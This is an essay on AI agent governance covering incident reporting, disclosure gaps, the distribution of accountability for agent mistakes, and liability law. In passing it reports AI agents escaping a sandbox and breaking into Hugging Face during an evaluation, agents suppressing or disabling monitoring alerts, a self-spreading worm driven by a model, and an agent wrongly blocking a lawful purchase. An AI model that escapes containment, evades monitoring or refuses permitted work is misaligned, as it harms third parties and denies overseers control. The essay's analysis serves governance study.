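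Chan expected companies to take security seriously and saw no clear evidence yet of trouble with neutrality or interoperability. The only task that clearly needed government was letting others verify official IDs that agents present. Otherwise, Chan thought governments should mostly monitor for now. For example, consumer agencies could test new agents, and statistical agencies could track how widely firms use them. If companies were failing, governments could bring them together to write standards, regulate them, or set up trusted institutions to supply what was missing. Chan warned that this might not work either, because governments may lack the technical skill and users may avoid government-built systems for fear of surveillance.

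The predictions about products have held up fairly well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, which means many companies had settled on a common way to connect agents to tools. Twenty also documented a way for users to pause or stop the agent. But the researchers found no documented way to stop four others, even though these agents run autonomously and a stop button is about the simplest control a user could ask for.

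### After the July break-in

Chan, writing before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, said that companies protect what their customers care about. But these agents were taking part in an internal evaluation and had no customers. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident harmed an uninvolved third party. This supports the premise that companies neglect outsiders.

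It also makes "monitor for now" harder to carry out. A consumer agency can test an agent that is on sale, but learns about an unreleased one only if the company reports to it. Arnold and Llerena concluded that state laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in.

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It's unclear whether escaping from a sandbox counts as deception, or whether a break-in that injured nobody shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A company would have to answer such questions before it knew whether to file a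 report, even though reports are meant to help the authorities answer them.

Companies have shared some information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in its *Progress Update* an agreement under which member companies exchange information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack them and dangerous capabilities. Chan cited the agreement as a sign of what private cooperation could do. But it doesn't pool records of how agents behave across many businesses. In a separate text, the Forum defines incident reporting as a different activity, namely a formal notice to a government body.

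*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once the July break-in was public, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. These incidents evidently weren't very hard to find. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Chan had predicted that companies might act together if failures threatened the whole industry's reputation. The work on a standards body looks like an example, although it came after the failure.

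The events of 2026 therefore justify one change to Chan's advice, which is to require AI companies to report risks before anyone is badly hurt. Governments can't monitor risks inside the companies otherwise. The case for leaving spending limits and undo functions to companies is about as strong as it was, and the break-in didn't show that officials would design better sandboxes than OpenAI's engineers.

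### A blocked bottle of cleaning fluid

An office manager asks her AI purchasing agent to order a €12 bottle of isopropyl alcohol to clean the printer heads. The purchase is lawful, but the agent replies that it can't complete the order. An automated rule somewhere between the model and the supplier has classified the bottle as a hazardous chemical.

Suppose a rule stops an employee's AI agent from making a purchase, and the message she receives doesn't identify who wrote the rule. If it was her own finance department, she can ask for an exception. If it was the agent's developer, she can contact customer support, which may not know the reason or be free to disclose it. If it was the payment network, she may have no contract with the company that blocked her. If a legislature had banned the purchase, she could read the ban, complain to her representative and perhaps challenge it in court.

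A policy engine's log may show which rule blocked the order, but the manager has no general right to see the log. The EU AI Act's duty to explain a decision wouldn't help her, because it covers only high-risk systems.

Chan notes that regulation made it easier for credit card holders to dispute fraudulent charges, which is a useful precedent. That rule helps when a payment goes through but shouldn't have. A similar rule for wrongly blocked payments could require the company that blocked the payment to identify itself, give its reason and have a person reconsider within a few days.

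For a €12 bottle this may be excessive, since the manager can order it herself in two minutes. Appeals matter more when people have no easy way around the agent, or when the same rule blocks the same purchase for everybody. A supporter of platform controls might answer that dissatisfied customers can switch to another agent, which works if the agent's developer wrote the rule. But if the rule comes from the model provider, a different agent may block the same bottle, because Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

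Government rules can be just as hard to challenge. In August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting the most advanced models before release, and that only companies that might take part would know the details. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged the president to publish the framework. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments.

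In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to decide which harms the public should accept in return for AI's benefits. Austin also objects to officials making such choices in private meetings without political accountability. In a poll Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. That is good evidence that people want public rules, but it doesn't show that they would support any particular one.

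The premise about authorship concerns procedure. People need to be able to read a rule, learn why it exists and ask someone other than its author to reconsider it. A payment network that allowed this would meet the standard better than a secret government framework, though the network's managers still wouldn't be accountable to voters.

### What developers disclose unasked

A buyer who wants a safer agent, or an applicant who wants to challenge one, first needs information. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers make public about their agents. From 95 candidates, they chose 30 general-purpose agents that were publicly available and either popular or made by a prominent company. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety. They read public documents and wrote to the developers, but didn't test the agents.

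No information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share of missing entries was highest for agents that businesses use to automate their work (66%) and lowest for chat-based agents (44%).

| Information | Agents with nothing public, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| Testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Default disclosure that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A company safety framework | 10 |
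| Guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |

Developers disclosed little even about the agents that work with the least supervision. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, but developers published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13. The other developers might point to tests of the underlying model, but such tests can miss problems that come from an agent's tools, memory and permissions.

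An agent without published safety results isn't necessarily unsafe, since the company may run careful tests and keep the results private. Staufer and colleagues also report that developers publish more about capabilities than about safety, but the gap is modest on one measure. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine agents and internal safety results for at most five. Many of these companies apparently publish few test results of any kind.

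The researchers wrote to every company and gave it four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% replied, and only four developers sent substantive comments. An earlier version of the Index covered 67 agents, and Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, reported that fewer than 10% of the developers disclosed external safety evaluations. The later Index documented outside testing for three of 30 agents, or 10%. The selection criteria changed too much for these figures to show a trend, but outside testing was evidently uncommon even in the later sample, which was restricted to prominent products.

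Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish "deployment cards" with figures on how their models behave in use, such as how often agents attempt to escape their restrictions. They hope that if one company did so, others would feel social pressure to follow. The Index gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. One company's example had not yet led the others to match it, though they may catch up with time. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary.

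### Finding someone to answer for the harm

An injured person also has to find out whose agent caused the injury. Staufer and colleagues found that developers of only seven of the 30 agents published stable technical details that websites could use to verify the agent's visits. Six agents explicitly presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. If one of them placed and cancelled fifty orders at a small stationery shop, the owner might never learn that the customer was an agent or whose agent it was.

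Hadfield and colleagues describe a form of identity binding that came out of a workshop in August 2026. A shop could check an agent's identifier with a registry before accepting an order, and the name behind the identifier would stay private unless due process of law required disclosure. They stress that companies could start doing this without new legislation or a new government body.

The registry may give the shop owner a name, but to get her money back, she also needs someone to decide whether the agent caused the loss and make the responsible party pay. Even disclosing the name depends on a legal process. Checking an identifier would also be optional, so an owner who hadn't checked might have nothing to trace.

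For small losses, a private remedy may still be better. If the cancelled orders cost the shop €60 in wasted packaging, a lawsuit would cost more than it recovered, while a payment company could refund the money the same afternoon. Courts become essential when the loss is large, the parties dispute what happened, or the company that runs the refund scheme is to blame.

### Those who stay outside

Voluntary schemes bind only those who join. The September accord has six signatories, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers the companies that signed it. The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have similar limits. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese business-news account, reports that the body's first round of evaluations isn't expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the body might cover them later if their models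 become capable enough. Meta released Muse, a system for agents, that same month.

A legislature can require every large developer to report incidents, whether or not Meta agrees, and can fine those that don't. This is the strongest part of the fourth premise, and it concerns companies that regulators can locate and penalize.

The law is much less effective against someone the authorities can't find. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. A criminal who released one wouldn't need an account with an AI company and wouldn't file an incident report. Police could prosecute the criminal afterwards if they worked out who it was.

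A payment network's checks apply even to a fraudster's agent, so the law isn't the only thing that can bind people who refuse to take part. But the network protects only its own transactions.

Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover open models and agents as well as the leading companies' products. Such reporting could help even when nobody can identify a worm's developer, because a victim could still report the worm.

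### Is the law too slow?

Agents are admittedly spreading faster than legislatures act. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by the internet company Cloudflare that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

But people don't always have to wait for a new statute. Fraud was illegal before AI agents existed, and the Dutch tax authority had to answer for its scoring system under general data protection law. When new rules are necessary, a legislature can leave the details to an agency that can revise them. Arnold and Llerena recommend narrow powers of this kind for incident reporting, because an event that is alarming this year may be well understood in two years. They would also let a company send a short notice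 while it is containing an incident and a full account later.

A law that is slow to pass can still allow fast action. American regulators standardised circuit breakers only after a market crash, but an exchange doesn't need a new law each time it halts trading. Slow lawmaking matters most for statutes that fix technical details, and for the first victims of a new kind of harm, who usually suffer it before the rule exists.

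### Is it too ill-informed?

The best evidence for this objection comes from the state reporting laws. Three legislatures adopted the same definition of a serious incident, which arguably did not cover the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out autonomously. A company's engineers might have written a better definition.

Arnold and Llerena reply that governments know too little partly because they require so little reporting. Existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. In July, outsiders still didn't know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether earlier incidents had given any warning.

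OpenAI and METR have since answered some of these questions without a court order, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. However, Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI explained its part in it, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet. A company can stay silent when there is no victim to expose it, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. As a partial remedy, they suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

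Information also has to reach someone who can use it. Some state laws restrict what a state may share about AI companies' internal use of their models. A report about an agent that threatens national security could then stay with a state office that has neither the staff nor the authority to respond.

### Is it too national?

The shop owner might be in Lisbon, the agent's user in Manila and its developer in California, so no single legislature governs all three. But the industry is concentrated enough that a few governments could regulate most of it. In the 2025 Index, companies incorporated in the United States developed 21 of the 30 agents, and Chinese companies developed five. Kolt argued from the earlier Index, in which 67% of developers were American, that efforts to govern agents should at first focus on the United States.

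The US government, however, has so far favoured voluntary commitments, and the shop owner in Lisbon can't vote in US elections. The EU can set conditions for agents that companies sell in Europe, which gives her some protection. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so regulators elsewhere could learn of an incident reported in Brussels.

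### Who captures whom?

Companies may also shape public rules to suit themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the leading AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Other companies have obstructed rules they disliked. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it.

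This is good evidence of corporate influence, but it isn't a reason to leave the rules to companies. The planned standards body would let three of the largest developers write the rules directly, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three developers intend to proceed without government oversight. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may have no say in its standards.

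Public authorities can at least make capture easier to detect by publishing drafts, inviting comments and letting courts review the result. These safeguards work only when officials use them. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the unpublished White House framework. Labs that haven't seen the framework can't identify any clauses that favour their larger competitors.

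## How platform controls move accountability between actors

Suppose the office manager's purchasing agent pays €10,000 to a company whose name resembles her usual supplier's. The company is insolvent, and her firm can't get the money back. Responsibility may involve four parties. The operator of the agent's platform could have stopped the payment with a spending limit. The model provider knew from its tests that the model sometimes confuses similar names. The office manager has to explain the loss, and her firm has to bear it.

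In simpler accidents, the same person often has the power to prevent the harm, knowledge of the risk, the duty to explain what happened and liability for it. A shopkeeper who leaves a puddle on the floor could have mopped it up, knew it was there, has to explain it to the customer who slips, and has to pay for her broken wrist. With AI agents, these four more easily end up with different people, and platform controls can separate them further or bring them back together.

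Accountability also differs from liability. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) draws on Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who considers people accountable if they have to justify their conduct to others who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Paying compensation is only one possible consequence. The office manager may have to justify her conduct even if she owes no compensation, and an insurer may pay for a loss without having to justify anything.

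### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum found the same problem in software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its designers had replaced the hardware safety locks of earlier models with software that contained errors, and hospital operators had grown used to pressing a key to continue after frequent error messages.

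Nissenbaum argued that holding one person accountable for a harm doesn't make the others less accountable, and that accountability is separate from compensation. She also wanted sellers of defective consumer software to be strictly liable, meaning a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Mukherjee and Chang (2026), who cite him in *Operational Agency*, think that systems of several agents widen this gap. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

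The term "accountability chasm" seems too strong for the mistaken payment. Everyone involved is an identifiable person or company, and the difficulty is choosing which of them to hold accountable. Engineers influence that choice when they decide where to put an approval screen, a setting or a log.

### Approval screens and the user

An approval screen gives the user a last chance to stop a payment, but it also creates evidence that she let it through. She risks becoming what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame when a system fails despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice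 at flying by hand at high altitude and only a few minutes to work out what was happening, yet they received much of the blame.

An office manager on her sixtieth approval of the week is in a somewhat similar position to the pilots. By then she may be approving almost anything, as Anthropic's testers did. But unlike the pilots, who couldn't decline their emergency, she can click "reject", and a good screen may give her all the information she needs to decide. It is fair to shift blame to her if she also gets the power and knowledge to make the decision.

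In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, with short requests that make the risk clear. It also advises firms to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and very fast responses a sign of fatigue.

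These figures could protect the manager. If she approved 300 payments last month at four seconds each, the firm had good reason to know that her approval was a weak check, and would struggle to blame her alone. But IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ markedly from the norm, because their oversight may be compromised. If everyone else in the office approves every request, this method would flag the one reviewer who reads them.

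### Settings and the deployer

If a platform offers a spending limit but leaves it off by default, a firm that loses €10,000 will probably be told it should have turned the limit on. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents, leaves much of the work of restricting agents to deployers. According to IMDA, it launched with limited security controls and has permissive default settings. IMDA advises firms that deploy it to tighten the settings, give the agent its own credentials and test the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions.

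This is sensible advice for a firm that already wants OpenClaw, but it leaves each firm to discover the same weaknesses separately. A safer default would also protect firms that never read IMDA's guidance.

How much responsibility moves to the deployer should depend on how the platform presents the choice. If the setup page requires an administrator to enter a limit or type "none" before continuing, the deployer has made a decision. If the setting is four menus deep, the deployer may not know there was a decision to make, and the setting mainly helps the platform operator avoid blame.

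### Logs and the person they name

Logs and identity binding help an investigator find out whose agent made a payment. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person, or a department, and recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. The finance director could then establish within minutes that the agent was acting for the office manager.

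A log usually identifies whoever was closest to the action. It may show that the manager approved the payment at 14:02, but it won't show that the platform company decided two years earlier to ship the product without a limit. A fairer record would include the settings in force and exactly what the approval screen displayed.

Hydari and Muzaffar add that an agent may respond to the same request with different steps on different occasions, so the record has to cover the tools it called and the choices it made as well as the outcome. If the platform operator has the only copy of this record, the firm has to request evidence from the company it may want to sue.

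### Design and the duty of care

A platform operator can change how agents behave for all its customers at once, which no customer can do. Mukherjee and Chang propose one way for courts to judge whether this power over design was used with care, which is to treat an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A court would then work out how people, companies and AI systems contributed to the harm and divide culpability among developers, deployers and users, without making the AI system a defendant.

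In the payment case, a court taking this approach could count a missing spending limit against the platform operator. If the operator had supplied a limit and the firm had switched it off, the lack of a limit would count against the firm instead.

Mukherjee and Chang find a precedent in Roman law for linking liability to delegated authority. Enslaved people had no legal personhood, but they could do business with a fund that their master let them manage. Creditors could claim the full debt from the master if he had ordered the deal, or up to the value of the fund if the deal was part of managing it. An AI agent's spending limit resembles the fund, except that a supplier today usually can't see the limit.

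A duty of care could also correct an incentive for platforms not to build controls. Mukherjee and Chang explain that in American copyright law, vicarious liability (liability for somebody else's wrong) depends on having the right and ability to supervise. They apply this to users, but the same reasoning would affect platforms. A company that built a stop button would gain the ability to supervise and might become liable, while a company that built nothing would be safer from liability. Under a duty of care, the lack of a stop button would itself be evidence of carelessness.

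To assess a platform's safety architecture, a court would need evidence of how people used it as well as how it was designed. An approval screen can look like a safeguard on a diagram even if users click through it. The general American duty that Mukherjee and Chang cite concerns conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. Courts are usually more reluctant to recognise a duty to protect others from purely financial losses, such as the firm's €10,000.

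### One payment under three designs

The table compares the mistaken payment under three versions of the platform. In the first column, the platform has no spending limit. In the second, it has a limit, but the firm never turned it on. In the third, the platform sent the office manager an approval request for the payment, and she approved it.

| | No limit offered | Limit left off | Payment approved |
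|---|---|---|---|
| **Could have prevented it** | The platform operator; the firm, by setting a limit at its bank | The firm; the operator, with a safer default | The manager, if the screen revealed the error |
| **Knew of the risk** | Mainly the operator, which can see mistakes across all its customers | The operator; the firm, if the setup page explained the risk | The operator; the manager, if the screen explained the risk |
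| **Has to explain it inside the firm** | Whoever chose the product | Whoever configured it | The manager |
| **Bears the loss at first** | The firm | The firm | The firm |

The bottom row never changes because the money came out of the firm's account. The design affects which employee has to explain the loss and how strong a case the firm has for recovering the money from someone else.

If the platform offered no limit, the firm can argue that the product lacked a basic safeguard. The operator can reply that the firm knew what it was buying and could have asked its bank for a limit. If the platform offered a limit but it was off, the argument depends on how the platform presented the setting.

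The manager's accountability for the approved payment depends on what she saw. If the screen displayed only an amount and a company name that looked right, she had the power to stop the payment but no reason to do so. If it also warned that the firm had never paid this account before, she had a reason as well, although the log would show the same click in either case.

Contracts may determine who bears the losses from an AI agent before anyone discusses what is fair. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves these losses with the client. A firm that accepts such terms may have little claim against the other party, however bad the design was.

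### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, since that party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance each year of losing €10,000 on a mistaken payment. The expected loss is 0.02 × €10,000 = €200 a year. The operator could add a spending limit, the firm could build its own check, or the user could verify every payment by hand. The figures below are illustrative and are based on the assumption that each precaution would eliminate the risk.

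| Who takes the precaution | Annual cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | €5 | €195 |
| Deployer | €80 | €120 |
| User | €150 | €50 |

Each precaution is worth taking by itself, but all three together would cost €235, more than the expected loss. Under the test, the operator bears the loss even if the user approved the payment. An approval screen tends to shift blame towards the user, for whom prevention is most expensive.

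The result depends on how many customers the operator has, because it spreads the cost of the limit over all of them. If the limit costs €50,000 a year to build and maintain, an operator with 10,000 customers pays €5 for each. A start-up with 500 customers would pay €100 for each, so the deployer's €80 check would be cheaper.

The choice also depends on how much of the loss each control prevents. If the operator's limit prevented only half of the expected loss, the total cost would be €105 (€5 for the limit and €100 in remaining expected losses), so the deployer's check would again be the better choice. A limit can also delay legitimate payments. If it delayed ten urgent payments a year at a cost of €20 each, it would cost €205 to prevent an expected loss of €200.

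The platform's design also changes what it costs to set a limit. Once the operator has built an optional limit, the firm may be able to turn it on in three minutes, for perhaps €3 of an administrator's time. The operator could turn it on for every firm for even less, but it doesn't know whether a particular firm needs a limit of €400 or €40,000. The firm is better placed to choose the number, but the operator can more easily make sure that it does. This is another reason to prefer a setup page that requires an answer.

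In principle, the parties could solve this themselves. The firm could pay the operator €20 a year for the limit, and both would gain. But the firm would first have to know about the 2% risk, and the operator is more likely to have that figure. The operator also has a reason to exaggerate its costs if a court will compare them.

The test leaves out several things that people reasonably care about. It does not consider whether anyone lied, or whether losing €10,000 would bankrupt one party and hardly affect another. It also determines only who pays, so the operator could refund the money without telling the finance director what went wrong.

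### Responsibility without the controls

Hydari and Muzaffar explain how a company can lose control over decisions for which it remains responsible. In the past, much of a firm's governance was built into its purchasing software. Approval workflows enforced the rules, permissions showed who had authority, and logs preserved the evidence. If the firm hands its purchasing to a general-purpose agent, the agent chooses among outside services and interprets requests such as an employee's instruction to use the regular supplier unless another is much cheaper.

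This instruction now works as a company rule, but it has no official owner, version history or test record. If the agent pays the wrong company because of it, the firm must answer for the payment but cannot show who adopted the rule or when. Hydari and Muzaffar call the growing burden of such instructions "rule debt". Someone will eventually have to find them all, test them and reconcile them with the firm's official rules.

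An agent can take over the place where people give instructions and software routes the work without taking over the place where evidence, review and responsibility sit. Whether a firm can safely hand over a task depends on how easily it can check the result and whether someone else can take responsibility for it. If software reads the total on an invoice, the result is easy to check, and a contractor can guarantee its accuracy. Approving a new supplier takes judgement, and the firm remains responsible for the decision. A lawyer likewise remains responsible for a brief she files, even if software checked every citation perfectly.

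A firm could therefore have the agent read invoices and draft payments while the firm's own system keeps the list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts. If that system had refused any account not on the list, it would have stopped the €10,000 payment.

The theory also predicts that a party will invest in records and reviews if it controls them and benefits from improving them. If the platform operator keeps the logs but the firm bears the losses, the operator has less reason to make the logs useful.

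*Redrawing the AI Map* offers seven propositions with illustrations but no data on how many firms have accumulated rule debt. Firms can also avoid the loss of control by writing their rules for a policy engine and recording an owner and a version history for each one. The paper's argument is most convincing for the informal instructions that employees type into prompts, which nobody else may ever read.

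Responsibility may also become easier to transfer over time. Hydari and Muzaffar point to certification, warranties and insurance, and to American robo-advisers, which give automated investment advice. They operated under the existing rules for investment advisers, and staff at the securities regulator clarified what it expected of them. A registered adviser remained answerable as automation spread.

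### What Singapore asks of deployers

IMDA also holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do, but it differs in giving deployers a list of ways to keep or regain control.

Version 1.5 of its framework, published on 20 May 2026, contains a diagram of the companies behind an agent and separates platform providers from system providers and app developers. In the case of the mistaken payment, the company that built the purchasing agent may have built it on another company's platform, and may be unable to change that platform's payment controls or logs. If the firm complains only to the agent's developer, it may not reach anyone who can fix the problem.

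IMDA addresses the deployer rather than giving platform providers and app developers separate duties. IMDA says the deployer should use contracts to set out each party's obligations, and ask outside suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. The deployer should also look for technical features such as an identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, IMDA suggests considering another product or limiting what the agent may do.

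A large bank can negotiate on these points, but a firm with twenty employees will usually get the platform's standard terms. Narrowing the agent's job may therefore be the only part of the advice the smaller firm can follow. For example, it could let the agent prepare payments but not send them. The firm would then have the control it needs, but it would still have to do some of the work it wanted to avoid.

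Inside an organisation, IMDA's approach is more directly useful against the problem of many hands. IMDA suggests assigning different responsibilities to leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users before anything goes wrong. The accounting and consulting firm PwC did this in Singapore for a system that drafts parts of internal reports. One person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and specialists approve the text. In a small firm, one person may hold all of these roles.

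### Liability for defective software in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) overrules contracts for some harms. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products released after that date, though a substantial update to an older product can count as a new release.

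The directive treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when its product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect and this causes certain kinds of damage. Nissenbaum had asked for something similar 28 years earlier.

Suppose a household agent turns off the heating in January and the pipes burst. The homeowner can claim from the agent's developer. If a defective model caused the problem, she can also claim from the model provider, provided the developer integrated the model or agreed to its integration. Where several companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. This stops the problem of many hands from delaying her compensation, though it doesn't settle who was most to blame.

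Several of the rules deal directly with platform controls:

- **Updates.** A company that can still update its software remains in control of it. It can't escape liability by showing that a defect in that software arose after the sale.
- **Warnings.** A warning can't make a defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some careless use, which might cover a homeowner who clicks through her fortieth prompt of the evening. A court may still reduce her compensation if she was at fault.
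- **Attacks.** A company can't reduce its liability because somebody else, such as a hacker, exploited a flaw that made the product defective.
- **Logs.** If the law requires a product to keep logs and it can't, a court may presume that the product was defective. The same applies if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court requires.
- **Safety products.** A court has to consider whether a product sold to prevent damage failed to do so. A policy engine for home use could come under this rule.

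Liability rules for outside tools could discourage platforms from vetting them. A manufacturer is responsible for a third party's component if it authorised or consented to the connection, but merely making the connection possible doesn't count as consent. A platform that vets each tool may therefore take on more liability than one that lets customers connect anything. Platforms might still prefer to vet tools, because vetting could reduce accidents and therefore claims.

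The directive doesn't help the firm that lost €10,000. It gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, even for a consumer, or discrimination, so the job applicant whom a hiring agent unfairly rejected can't use it either. The firm and the applicant would need claims under other law, such as contract or equality law. Companies can't contract out of liability under the directive, but they can still write their own terms for many of the losses that business agents are most likely to cause.

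The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation, prompted partly by recent incidents with agents, including some during pre-release tests. The product liability directive is of little use for incidents during such tests, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

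Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that European lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the rules. One Green member of the European Parliament said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is a fair answer to people who think liability is bad for innovation, but the product directive already covers exploding chargers, and the difficult cases involve lost payments and rejected applicants.

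### Blaming the machine in California

California has taken a narrower approach by removing one defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, which came into force on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, if a company's agent places and cancels fifty orders at a stationery shop, the company can't tell a court that the agent did it by itself.

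Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants from blaming the AI, but it doesn't make them automatically liable. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people or companies.

This may make approval screens more useful to defendants. If the firm sued the platform operator in California over the €10,000, the operator couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it could produce the record of the manager's click. A court would then need to know what the screen showed her and how many other requests she had dealt with that day.

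### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers or interferes with the public at large. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

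The state alleges that OpenAI had the power to make its systems safer and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability is one of the issues that defendants can still contest under Assembly Bill 316.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but the reply could also help the case against the company, because a problem that every laboratory has identified is easier to foresee.

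Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the break-in. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure has become part of the case against OpenAI, and other AI companies will probably consider this when deciding how much to publish after an incident.

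## Who may admit or shut out an agent

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anybody's permission. Most agents instead enter a website by logging in as a customer who has asked them to, but the website's owner may still object. The office manager might want her purchasing agent to order from a supplier that accepts only human shoppers, and both she and the supplier could claim the final say. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up, have been fighting over this since 2025. In August 2026 an appeal court ruled for Perplexity, largely because of which computer was communicating with Amazon.

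### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can browse a shop and buy things at the user's request. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. Amazon repeated this after the launch, but Perplexity carried on.

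The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active. A user-agent string is a short line of text that a browser normally sends when it requests a page, and it identifies the software making the request. If Perplexity had used such a string, Amazon could have turned the Assistant away and still served the same customer when she shopped by hand. The string is a weak form of identification because the software's maker can write anything in it, whereas outsiders can verify a well-designed agent ID.

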